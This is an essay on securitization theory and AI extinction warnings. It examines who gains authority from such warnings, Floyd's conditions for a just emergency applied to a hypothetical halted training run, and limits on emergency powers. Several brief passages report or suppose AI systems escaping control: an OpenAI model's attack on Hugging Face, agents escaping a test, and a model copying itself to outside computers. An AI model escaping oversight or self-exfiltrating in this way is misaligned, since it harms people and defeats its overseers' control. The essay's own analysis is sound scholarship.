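If an agency had the power to halt AI training, someone would have to decide when AI had become dangerous enough to do so. Securitization theory predicts that the people who make such decisions gain authority. Wæver wrote that people in power can always try to securitize an issue to control it, and he compared their opponents to players in a game where the other side may change the rules at any time. According to Critical Legal Thinking, securitizing actors usually already hold office or influence, which suggests that emergencies mainly strengthen people who already have power.

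Who gains authority depends at least as much on the proposed remedy as on the threat. Suppose governments agree that AI could cause human extinction. If the remedy is a treaty, diplomats and inspectors gain authority. If it is classified testing, intelligence agencies do. If it is safety research on unreleased models, the companies that own the models do. People in all of these groups could quote the same sentence from the Center for AI Safety in support.

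Voters can later remove a minister who invokes the survival of the nation, and judges may review what the government did. But nobody elects a spokesperson for humanity, and there is no world government to take up the powers that such a speaker asks for. Any authority created by the claim that AI threatens human survival will therefore go to existing states, companies or experts.

### Existential security and its critics

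Before studying the ten cases of macrosecuritization described earlier, Sears argued for making humanity's survival a goal of security policy. *Existential Security* (Sears 2020) covers threats that originate in human action and could cause anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. The memorial essay *Nathan Sears* lists artificial general intelligence among them. Sears found governments' two frameworks for such dangers inadequate. Human security protects individuals from harms such as hunger and repression. National security protects the state, and Sears thought that applying it could make the threats to humanity worse. Nuclear deterrence, for example, protects one country by putting everyone at risk. Sears's alternative, "existential security," put humankind in the place of the state and kept the rest of the Copenhagen School's logic.

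After Sears's death, Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, who had introduced the concept of riskification, replied to him in *Existential security* (2023). They credited him with making explicit what other scholars of existential risk had left vague, but argued that his proposal is itself a securitizing move and helps to create the single "humanity" it sets out to protect.

Hobson and Corry asked who gets to define humanity. People who spoke for civilization in the past often excluded others from it, classing them with nature as "savages." Talk of humanity as one endangered species can also hide who caused a danger and who is most exposed to it. They feared that a powerful group's interests would end up "posing as humanity." This objection is stronger for climate change, because it harms some countries far more than others. Extinction would leave no survivors to benefit, but the objection still applies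 to measures for preventing it. A worldwide ceiling on computing power, for example, would most hurt countries that hoped to catch up.

Hobson and Corry also worried that the habits of state security would persist when the planet, rather than the state, was being protected. Wæver had modeled the theory on the practices of twentieth-century states, including secrecy and the division of the world into friends and enemies, and Sears assumed that its logic would stay the same whatever was under threat. Treating risks as threats would extend those habits further, because precaution against a risk has no end point. Most of the well-known warnings about AI propose lasting precaution, so the authority they create may be milder than emergency power but harder to withdraw.

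Their last concern was that existential security would become the work of a "global security elite" within existing international hierarchies. They gave no example of such an elite. The closest precedent is probably the 1968 treaty on nuclear proliferation, which let five states keep their bombs while international inspectors checked that others did not build any. That treaty preserved a hierarchy and probably also made nuclear war less likely, so an arrangement with an elite is not necessarily bad. AI governance is also unequal. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that had joined none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. Most of those initiatives were not about extinction, so the inequality does not come from warnings about it.

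### Democratic control of existential-risk work

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already asked who should decide which risks humanity takes. They were criticizing their own field, since both worked at research centers devoted to existential risk, Cremer at Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge. They called the field "decidedly elitist," using the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. Most of the field's members worked in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from a few very rich donors. One of them, Open Philanthropy, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. Cremer and Kemp also rejected the defense that scholars merely explore ideas. Boris Johnson, then prime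 minister, had cited the philosopher Toby Ord on existential risk, and a think tank was passing the field's advice to the British government.

They feared that politicians would use these ideas to justify emergency powers, which are easier to justify when people are more afraid. Their main example was nuclear weapons. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let one person, the president, order a nuclear attack, and to keep more military secrets than ever before. They also cited a study of natural disasters, which found more deaths in countries whose governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That result is only suggestive, since a badly run state might both rely on emergency powers and fail to save people.

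Cremer and Kemp wanted scholars to submit their policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for approval. They cited research in which diverse groups made more accurate judgments than less diverse groups of individually better judges. They also argued that citizens have good reason to refuse reckless measures, since they would bear the consequences. But they seem too confident in the public during emergencies. Bush was most popular in the weeks after September 11, when the government was claiming its widest powers. An assembly also cannot judge a measure if officials keep the reasons for it secret. The proposal works better for choosing among policies than for choosing what to study, since few citizens would have voted to fund research on extinction by AI twenty years ago.

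In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that the field preferred research on safe AI to stopping or delaying AI, but many of the people who now warn of extinction want a ban. They described bans as simpler than trying to steer which technologies arrive first, but did not consider what a ban might need to work. Yudkowsky's version relies on airstrikes. A democratic assembly would have to approve the enforcement as well as the ban.

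### Scientists and safety researchers

Some scientists who signed extinction warnings have gained official roles. After the Bletchley summit, Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and a signer of the one-sentence statement, to chair an international scientific report on AI safety backed by some thirty countries. In October 2024, as Bareis and colleagues note, the European Commission named him chair of a group drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped write a California bill that would have set up an oversight board, required safety tests and made companies legally liable, but Governor Newsom vetoed it that year.

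Most of these roles carry influence but little power. Bengio's report reviews evidence but does not recommend policies, and the European code is voluntary. Newsom vetoed the bill against the Center's wishes. He then sought advice on what to do next from a group co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill.

Li's appointment also complicates the causal claim, because it suggests that Newsom wanted expertise in AI and did not require a warning about extinction. Bengio had won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, years before he signed, so governments would probably have consulted him anyway. The Center for AI Safety is better evidence that the warnings brought authority, because it was founded in 2022 and lawmakers had little other reason to listen to it. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic promised to admit in 2026 would also gain access,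 but they would work at the invitation of the company they were checking.

### The companies

In the 2024 version of their article, Cremer and Kemp added that the field's dominant outlook suits elites who contribute to existential risk. AI companies are the obvious example. In *Frontier Panic* (2026), the geographer Stephanie Wakefield made a similar charge from a very different political position. She wants more freedom to experiment with AI and fears that safety rules will stifle a new culture. She argued that an authority can announce a catastrophe and then secure its own position by holding the catastrophe back.

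Wakefield's best evidence is the history of the term "frontier model." It had loosely meant any leading system, but in July 2023 an influential paper defined frontier AI by its potential for severe danger to the public. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that month, and in September Britain renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Wakefield concluded that the label makes it seem that only the companies and safety organizations that understand a model can govern it. Her account does describe how a definition can affect who has authority. But she also compared stories of AI systems going rogue to speculation about flooded cities, even though the article opens with a real attack by an OpenAI model on Hugging Face.

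AI companies have had access to governments. Rishi Sunak met their leaders in May 2023 to discuss existential risk, among other things, and in 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council. Companies that took part in the secret federal review also know terms that their rivals may not.

But companies that dismissed the warnings also had access, because governments need to talk to whoever owns the technology. Meta sent representatives to Bletchley in 2023, a few months after its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called the idea of AI taking over the world preposterous. Warning of danger did not protect Anthropic, which in 2026 faced a Pentagon ban and an order that led it to withdraw two models. Washington at first rejected the calls for restraint that companies and their employees made that year. The White House accord then included outside auditors, which resembles a weak version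 of Amodei's first step. Any authority the companies gained from this was over themselves, not their competitors.

The companies also do not always want the authority that their warnings would give to others. Altman signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, but OpenAI opposed the California bill in 2024. Executives may like the prestige of a dangerous technology more than binding rules, or they may have sincerely believed that the bill was badly written or that the federal government should act instead.

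### Security agencies and heads of government

Security agencies have made the firmest gains in authority. The head of the National Security Agency now uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify for federal review, and an intelligence chief runs the Super Intelligence Force. However, developers can decline the review, and the Force has no new legal powers. The Commerce Department, which is not a security agency, cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models, but the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

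According to securitization theory, presidents and prime ministers should gain the most authority. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), an article on whether to frame climate change as a security issue, associates securitization with wider executive power, secrecy, the suspension of rights and a weaker rule of law. Biden's reporting duty expanded executive power slightly, but it lasted only about fifteen months. The Bletchley summit gave Sunak a prominent role in world diplomacy, but he declined to seek new powers over AI companies and lost office eight months after the summit.

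Trump had the best opportunity to use extinction warnings to expand his power, and he turned it down. Accepting that AI may kill everyone would require him to restrain American companies whose success he wants, whereas saying that foreign rivals or hackers may exploit AI gives him discretion over whom to restrict and lets him keep promoting the industry. The members of Congress who accept the extinction warnings want to legislate, which would also bind the president.

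### Two sources of authority

So far, extinction warnings have mostly brought people invitations and influence over the agenda, while national security claims have brought powers to compel and to classify. Without the extinction warnings, the Bletchley summit might not have taken place, or would have had a different subject. Bengio's report came out of that summit. The Center for AI Safety would also have had little part in California's bill. The national security gains would probably have happened anyway. The National Security Agency already had the job of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the government already used export controls against rivals, so officials could have extended both to AI.

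Authority first justified by protecting humanity can also come to be justified by national security. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which began during a wave of concern about the most extreme risks, kept its staff and its testing when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Hobson and Corry worried that efforts to protect humanity would adopt the practices of national security, and the renaming is the closest thing to evidence for this, although the institute was a national body from the start. The two justifications are also harder to separate in the United States, because Anthropic's announcement about Mythos helped prompt Trump's review order.

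### Harms that do not count as threats to survival

When some speakers gain authority, others may go unheard. *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma and the Absence of Gender* (Hansen, 2000) identifies two ways the Copenhagen School's theory misses people in danger. One, which Hansen calls "security as silence," arises when people cannot speak about a danger or would make it worse by speaking, as with women at risk of honor killings.

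Hansen called the other problem "subsuming security." Analysts using the theory look for collective referent objects with clear boundaries, such as a nation or a religious community. Gender rarely forms one, because a woman's danger is closely linked to her nationality, religion and other parts of her identity. Analysts therefore tend to treat her danger as individual and less important. Hansen proposed studying how authorities keep such problems classed as individual, and what people do with their bodies when they speak. *How to do things with silence* (2018) develops the point about silence by treating silence as something people do.

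Many harms that AI ethics researchers study are individual in this sense. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family after face recognition software matched him to a shoplifter he did not resemble. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly using an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. For years, officials handled the accusations as separate cases, which is close to what Hansen meant by keeping a problem individual. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The scandal did not threaten the survival of the Dutch nation, let alone humanity, so it could not be given the same weight as extinction in the language of security.

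Critics of extinction talk argue that it moves authority away from people who know about AI's present harms. After the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that AI's harms were already present and came from the people and companies that deploy it. In their view, extinction talk shifts the blame to the machine and favors engineers over experts on discrimination or labor. Bareis and colleagues repeat the related complaint that speculation about the future has steered American lawmaking away from present problems. They go too far in listing Marc Andreessen and JD Vance among those who moved extinction to the center of American policy, since Andreessen has ridiculed such fears and Vance has put winning the AI race first.

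The critics have some evidence of exclusion. Before Bletchley, more than a hundred unions, charities and other groups complained in an open letter to Sunak that his summit was closed, dominated by large technology companies and too focused on remote dangers. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* argues more generally that some people administer security while others receive it, as when governments increased surveillance of Muslim communities during the war on terror. Measures such as the constant monitoring in Bostrom's scenario could fall hardest on groups that the police already watch closely.

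Hansen's idea of silence fits the critics less well, because they publish, testify and appear in the press. It fits some people who worry about extinction at least as well. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An employee who believed that a model was dangerous therefore had a strong reason not to say so. The company then released former employees from the agreements and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

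Safety researchers answer that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. When the one-sentence statement came out, Dan Hendrycks said that societies can manage several risks at once, including bias and misinformation. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi support him on public opinion, since reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Independent testing and duties to report incidents can also expose both biased and dangerous systems. The reply is weaker on who gains authority, because a summit has a limited number of seats and testers who look for biological weapons may know little about welfare fraud. But where lawmakers had time to legislate, they gave present harms substantial attention. Most of the strict duties in the European Union's AI Act concern uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

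National security claims have done more visible damage to work on present harms than extinction warnings have. Britain's renamed institute does not work on bias, and when Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended its provisions on discrimination and lost jobs.

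## Should AI be kept out of emergency politics?

Ole Wæver would usually say that AI should be kept out of emergency politics. According to Baele and Thomson, his 1989 working paper gave more space to desecuritization than to securitization. Wæver was a peace activist as well as a scholar, and he wanted dissidents in Eastern Europe to be able to change their societies without frightening their governments into a crackdown. Other scholars defend emergency measures in some cases, and Rita Floyd has set out conditions for deciding which. Neither side was writing about AI, but their dispute covers most of what is at stake in, for example, a proposal to let a president stop a company from training a model.

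### The case for desecuritization

The most common complaint is that emergency treatment cuts debate short. Jef Huysmans argued that securitization demands speed, whereas normal politics is slow because it gives people time to object. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen points out that a government that has securitized an issue may withhold information about it, so the public cannot press for a return to normal politics even if, knowing the facts, it would want one. The secret federal review of AI models already has this effect on a small scale, because voters have not seen the threshold it uses and so cannot object to it.

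Claudia Aradau is more concerned with how security divides people into friends and enemies. Her main case is sex trafficking. Governments usually describe trafficked women as victims or migrants, and both labels keep them a security issue. Aradau proposed calling them workers, which makes their situation a matter of economics and politics. The threat from AI has no obvious human enemy, but emergency measures can still treat a group of people as one. The June 2026 directive on Claude Fable 5 shut out every foreign national, including people who worked for Anthropic.

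Emergency powers are also hard to end. The law professor Fiona de Londras gives an example in *The morality of security* (2022), a journal symposium by Floyd, Loader and colleagues on Floyd's theory. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 11, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered all member states to change their criminal law to cut off money for terrorism. The committees and offices this resolution led to have time-limited mandates, which the UN has always renewed, and the changes to national law never had a time limit. An emergency over AI could last as long, since developers would always be training another model.

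Wæver, Huysmans and Aradau differ over desecuritization. Wæver wants to return issues to ordinary bargaining, while Aradau wants to escape the logic of security altogether. Huysmans thought Wæver's preference was technical and managerial, based on what works rather than on a political or ethical commitment. Hansen defends Wæver partly by pointing out that he called desecuritization more "effective," and that the Danish word *effektiv* can also mean enabling. Floyd also notes that Wæver treated desecuritization as an ethical strategy, because it reveals the political choice behind every use of the security label.

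Wæver also allowed exceptions. He wrote that prospects are occasionally so worrying that responsibility requires securitization "in order to block the worst." People who expect AI to kill everyone could reasonably claim this exception, since it is hard to think of a worse outcome. But Wæver gave no general rule for recognizing such cases, because he thought each political situation is unique and a universal rule would hide a choice for which somebody should take responsibility.

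### The case for emergency measures

Paul Roe doubts that emergency lawmaking is as bad for democracy as Wæver suggested. He argues that parliaments usually pass the new laws and grant the new powers themselves. Congress passed the Patriot Act, though within about six weeks of the September 11 attacks and with little debate. It did not vote on the warrantless interception program that began in secret in October 2001. Roe adds that normal procedure does not guarantee mild measures, because legislatures can also do terrible things slowly and after full debate.

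Roe also argues that security measures need not harm anyone. He imagines a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. The police can arrest the burglars, which eliminates the threat. Homeowners can fit alarms and fences, which manages it. The city can open youth centers that teach job skills, which changes the relationship that produced the burglaries. Most proposals about AI, such as testing and incident reports, resemble the alarms. If Roe is right to call all three responses security, the criticism that security is a kind of war applies only to the arrests. But a definition this wide makes it harder to distinguish security from ordinary public policy, and Floyd prefers to keep the word "securitization" for exceptional cases.

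In *The Morality of Security* (2019), Floyd accepts most of the critics' account of the harm. Emergency measures can take away basic rights, expand police powers and alienate whole groups of people. One of her examples is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom armed police in London shot dead in 2005 because they mistook him for a terrorist. But she argues that such measures are not always wrong, and that a highly lethal epidemic, for example, might justify them. She later argued that the coronavirus pandemic had cast doubt on the view that desecuritization is morally superior.

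She modeled her theory on the just war tradition, which for centuries has tried to limit wars by stating when and how people may fight them. Her theory is likewise meant to restrain securitization, and its criteria are so strict that she thought perhaps no real securitization had ever met them.

### A halted training run

Floyd's theory has five conditions for starting a securitization, three for conducting it and three for ending it. The table applies them to an invented case. A president orders a company to stop a large training run for ninety days because evaluators fear that the finished model would escape human control and kill enormous numbers of people. The president relies on an emergency statute that Congress wrote for other purposes. Outside experts use the ninety days to examine the partly trained model.

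| Condition | What it requires | The ninety-day halt | Does it turn on the probability of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just reason | A real danger, likely enough, to the survival or essential character of a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals | This run must be dangerous, not just AI in general | Yes |
| Just referent | Whatever is in danger must meet basic human needs; innocent people always qualify | Humanity qualifies | No |
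| Right intention | The actor sincerely wants to protect what it says it is protecting | Fails if the president wants to punish the company | No |
| Proportionality of the decision | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, counting only the good of removing this threat | Slower job losses don't count in its favor | Yes |
| Chance of success | Better prospects than less harmful options | Must be likelier to work than a request or a new rule | Partly |
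| Proportionality of the measures | Measures fit the threat and address nothing else | Leaves the company's existing products alone | No |
| Necessity | Measures work, do the least harm possible, and harm the referent object less than giving up would | Lasts no longer than the examination needs | Partly |
| Discrimination | Officials respect a limited set of relevant human rights | No detention of the company's staff | No |
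| Timing of the end | A just securitization ends when the threat does; an unjust one ends at once | The run resumes if the experts find no danger | Yes |
| Action at the end | Officials should announce the end and stop both the measures and the security language | The president revokes the order publicly | No |
| Long-term aim | Officials repair the damage, so that no new emergency follows | Compensation, and a proper law for next time | No |

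The disputed probability that AI will kill everybody matters most at the start, because Floyd holds that a securitization can be justified only if there is a real threat to something worth protecting. The relevant risk is that of a single training run, which is smaller than the total risk people usually argue about. If AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everybody this century, spread evenly over a hundred large training runs, each run has about a one in a thousand chance of doing so. Floyd requires a "sufficiently high probability" without naming a figure, but one in a thousand seems unlikely to qualify.

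The same estimate fails Floyd's threshold but easily passes the test of proportionality. One chance in a thousand of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 8 million lives, far more harm than leaving chips idle for ninety days could cause. There is a good reason for the threshold, since a theory that counted only expected losses would let a tiny chance of extinction justify almost anything, including the constant surveillance in Bostrom's scenario. But the threshold would also forbid a cheap, temporary halt to a training run with a higher expected death toll than most wars. Some readers will think this shows the threshold is wrong, at least for mild measures.

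Evidence about the particular run could change the estimate. Evaluators who had caught the half-trained model copying itself to outside computers would have a much better case than evaluators with a general worry, but the evidence could still mislead them. Rataj (2022), in *Beyond Floyd's Just Securitization Theory*, argues that Floyd underrates this difficulty, citing research on states' uncertainty about one another's capabilities and intentions. Evaluators face a similar problem with an AI model, since they can miss abilities it has and cannot reliably tell what goals it has acquired. Floyd uses the evidence available at the time to judge whether emergency measures are the best option, but she requires the threat itself to be real, so a president could act reasonably and still lack a just cause.

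The other conditions can be applied without settling the probability of the threat. One is that the referent object must be worth protecting. Floyd thinks that among states, only democracies qualify, because only they meet the human need for autonomy. The Chinese government would fail this condition if it halted a training run to protect the Communist Party's rule, but it could pass if it acted to protect humanity.

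The directive on Fable 5 also does poorly on several of these conditions, however dangerous the model was. The Commerce Department gave no public reasons, so outsiders could not check its intention, and the directive covered foreigners in general rather than people likely to misuse the model. The directive does better on ending the measures, since the department publicly lifted them in less than three weeks.

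Floyd's condition on success is easier to meet than it sounds, because it compares a measure only with less harmful alternatives. A pause with a poor chance of preventing catastrophe would still meet it if asking companies to stop had a poorer chance. Opponents often say that a pause would be pointless because another company or China would carry on, but that alone does not show that it fails Floyd's condition.

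If every condition is met, the president may give the order but does not have to. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter from a later book, Floyd argues that emergency measures become a duty only after governments have tried feasible milder options at least once and seen them fail. Trying them provides evidence about whether emergency measures are needed and may shrink the threat. It also helps a government that can handle only a few emergencies choose among them. She makes an exception where the evidence is already sufficient. For example, a government with missiles flying toward it should shoot them down if it can, because it is too late for diplomacy.

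This rule is hard to apply to extinction. If Yudkowsky is right that humanity gets only one attempt, a government could not try a milder option, watch it fail and then do something stronger. He would say that AI is a case like the missiles. Someone who expects smaller incidents to reveal the danger gradually would say that governments have barely tried the milder options. Under Floyd's theory, the second person could still accept a temporary halt as permissible, but the two would disagree about whether the president had a duty to order it.

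### Using the conditions in a crisis

The criminologist Ian Loader doubts that officials would ever work through such a list. He argues in the symposium that they often deny they are securitizing anything, and that declaring an emergency means claiming there is no time to weigh evidence. Floyd replies that there is often some time. In Britain, for example, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with symptoms stay home and the legal start of the coronavirus lockdown. She adds that governments going to war usually try hard to justify the war in moral and legal terms, because those terms were familiar long before the crisis. On this reasoning, people who want ethical limits on an AI emergency need to make those limits familiar now.

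A greater limitation is that Floyd's conditions cover only exceptional measures. De Londras objected that the counterterrorism rules adopted after 2001 were meant to be permanent, so they would fall outside the theory even though they changed the law of nearly every country. Floyd accepted the point and suggested that a theory for lasting security measures would put more weight on fair procedure and public consent. Her present conditions hardly apply to the proposals in most prominent warnings about AI, which are for lasting precautions, including permanent inspection of chips and data centers.

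### Hansen's four forms of desecuritization

Returning an issue to normal politics is only one way to stop treating it as an emergency. Hansen found four forms of desecuritization in the work of scholars who had applied the concept, each with its own moral problem. The short history of AI policy has a rough parallel to each.

Change through stabilization is the form Wæver had in mind during the Cold War. Rivals accept each other as legitimate and reduce tensions, although the conflict remains in the background. The closest AI case is the incident channel and dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. Hansen worries that this form protects whoever already holds power. In the 1980s, Wæver advised Western governments not to directly support opposition groups in the East, because that would endanger détente. An understanding between the United States and China could likewise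 leave both governments, and the leading companies, free to keep building more dangerous systems.

In replacement, one threat leaves the security agenda as another enters it. For example, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran became calmer while northern Iraq became more of a security issue. American policy on AI followed this pattern when officials turned from models that evade human control to rivalry with China. Washington had never treated extinction as a full emergency, but the shift still replaced one potential emergency with another. Hansen notes that Wæver saw a better kind of replacement in Europe, where people came to fear the continent's own violent past instead of hostile neighbors. American officials moved in the opposite direction, from concern about a technology that could endanger everyone to concern about a foreign country.

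Andreas Behnke, following Schmitt, thinks that when people stop treating one issue as a security threat, another will inevitably replace it, because political communities need enemies. If he is right, critics who want people to stop talking about extinction should ask which fear will come next. Hansen does not treat Behnke's view as settled, and the next form of desecuritization is the main reason to doubt it.

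Rearticulation removes a threat by offering a political solution to the problem behind it. Denmark and the German states fought over their border in 1848 and again in 1864. After a referendum in 1920 and fair policies toward the minorities on each side, the border slowly stopped being a security issue, and no new threat had to replace it. California's 2025 law is a modest AI parallel because it turned loss of control from a frightening prospect into something companies must plan for and report. But reporting a danger doesn't remove it, whereas the ozone treaty dealt with the cause. Hansen warns that no conflict is ever finally closed, and that an apparent solution may only hide the original grievance.

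Silencing an issue removes it from public discussion without solving it. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programs helped male fighters return to civilian life, partly for fear that they would start fighting again. Officials mostly described the women who had fought as victims or camp followers, so the women missed out on this help. When Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, the federal duty to report on the largest models ended and nothing replaced it, so the danger of models evading human control dropped out of federal rules, though state legislatures kept discussing it. Silence can also cause trouble later. Yugoslavia's communist government discouraged talk of the massacres of the Second World War, and in the late 1980s nationalists used memories of them to rally support. A government that has not discussed loss of control over AI may have to do so for the first time after a disaster,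 when people are least patient.

### If normal politics is too slow

People who expect catastrophe reply that normal politics takes time, and there may not be enough of it. Any alternative to emergency politics needs to answer this objection. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law more than three years later. ChatGPT appeared in between, and legislators had to add rules for a kind of system that the first draft had barely considered. If AI can go from manageable to uncontrollable within months, and nobody gets a second chance, a delay that long could be fatal.

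Laws take a long time to write, but regulators can use them quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration can stop a clinical trial at once if volunteers face an unreasonable risk, and the company can then contest the decision. People don't treat this as a state of emergency, because Congress granted the power in advance. A similar law for AI would make the ninety-day halt part of normal politics. It would have to pass before the danger arrived, though, and legislatures tend to act fastest after a disaster, as Congress did in September 2001. Neither the law nor an emergency order would reach laboratories in other countries, so a president who wanted to stop a training run abroad would need an agreement or force.

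Emergency measures are also not reliably fast where speed matters. Washington responded much faster to the disputed flaw in Fable 5 than to the attack on Hugging Face. Quick action helps only if officials have correctly identified the danger, and open debate is one way they discover mistakes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the premise that time is so short. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and customers then have to reorganize their work around those products. American factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning defenses and institutions that would help however AI develops. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because one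 failure there could affect everyone, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great damage if AI turned out to be normal.

They explained later that year that "normal" did not mean harmless or predictable. They also wrote an article with some of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Both groups agreed that a far more capable kind of AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, and that governments should watch for companies using AI to make rapid, secret advances in AI.

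Slow adoption is a good answer to fears about mass unemployment or sudden economic collapse. It is a weaker answer to dangers that arise inside a laboratory, before there are any customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, escaped from a test. Resilience helps, since better-defended companies are harder to break into, but it depends on somebody surviving to recover. The joint article offers a better reply because it names a warning sign that governments can look for. If AI research inside the companies is speeding up sharply, the case for relying on slow adoption is weaker, and officials have a reason to act before any disaster.

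**Risk management.** A government that treats AI as a lasting risk can act before a threat is imminent. It can require tests at fixed points in a training run and a stop if the model shows certain abilities. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favor this approach over threat language, and it has the clear advantage that the rules can be in force before anyone is frightened. But the rules may test for the wrong abilities, because regulators can only list the dangers they have thought of. Precautionary rules also have no natural end point. Regular review, with power to loosen the rules as well as tighten them, would reduce the second problem but not the first.

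**Emergency powers with limits.** None of these approaches helps a government that faces an immediate danger without a suitable law. A Cato Institute article from October 2026, mainly about state governors, proposes setting limits on emergency powers before anyone uses them for AI. Many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but they cover almost any man-made disaster. They often let a governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property.

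Under the proposal, a governor would need an objective finding to declare an emergency, for example from technical experts independent of the company involved, that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. A lab's internal warning would not be enough without independent scrutiny. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as fourteen days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Lawmakers would also list which emergency powers apply to AI and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as seizing property.

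The article draws on the coronavirus pandemic, when questions about emergency powers came up too late. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let governors extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used the powers, and this timing made the changes more partisan than necessary.

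An automatic end date would help with the hardest of Floyd's conditions. Officials can rarely prove that a threat from AI is over, so measures meant to last until the danger passes could stay in place forever. An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants to extend them. Under US federal law, however, a national emergency can continue for as long as the president renews it, and presidents renewed the one Bush declared after September 11 every year for more than two decades. Requiring the legislature to vote on each extension would be a stronger check, although the UN's counterterrorism mandates show that a voting body can also come to approve extensions routinely.

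The proposal meets the objection about speed when AI has already caused harm. A governor could still act in the first hours after AI agents shut down a hospital or a power grid, and the legislature would have its say within days. The proposal does much less about a model that has not yet done any harm, the case that most concerns people who fear extinction. If the governor can act only after an incident, the power would come too late to prevent the harm they fear. If a company's private warning is enough, a governor could declare an emergency on evidence that nobody else has checked. A legislature could avoid both problems by letting independent test results count as the required finding, but evaluators would need access to the models and would have to start testing before the emergency.
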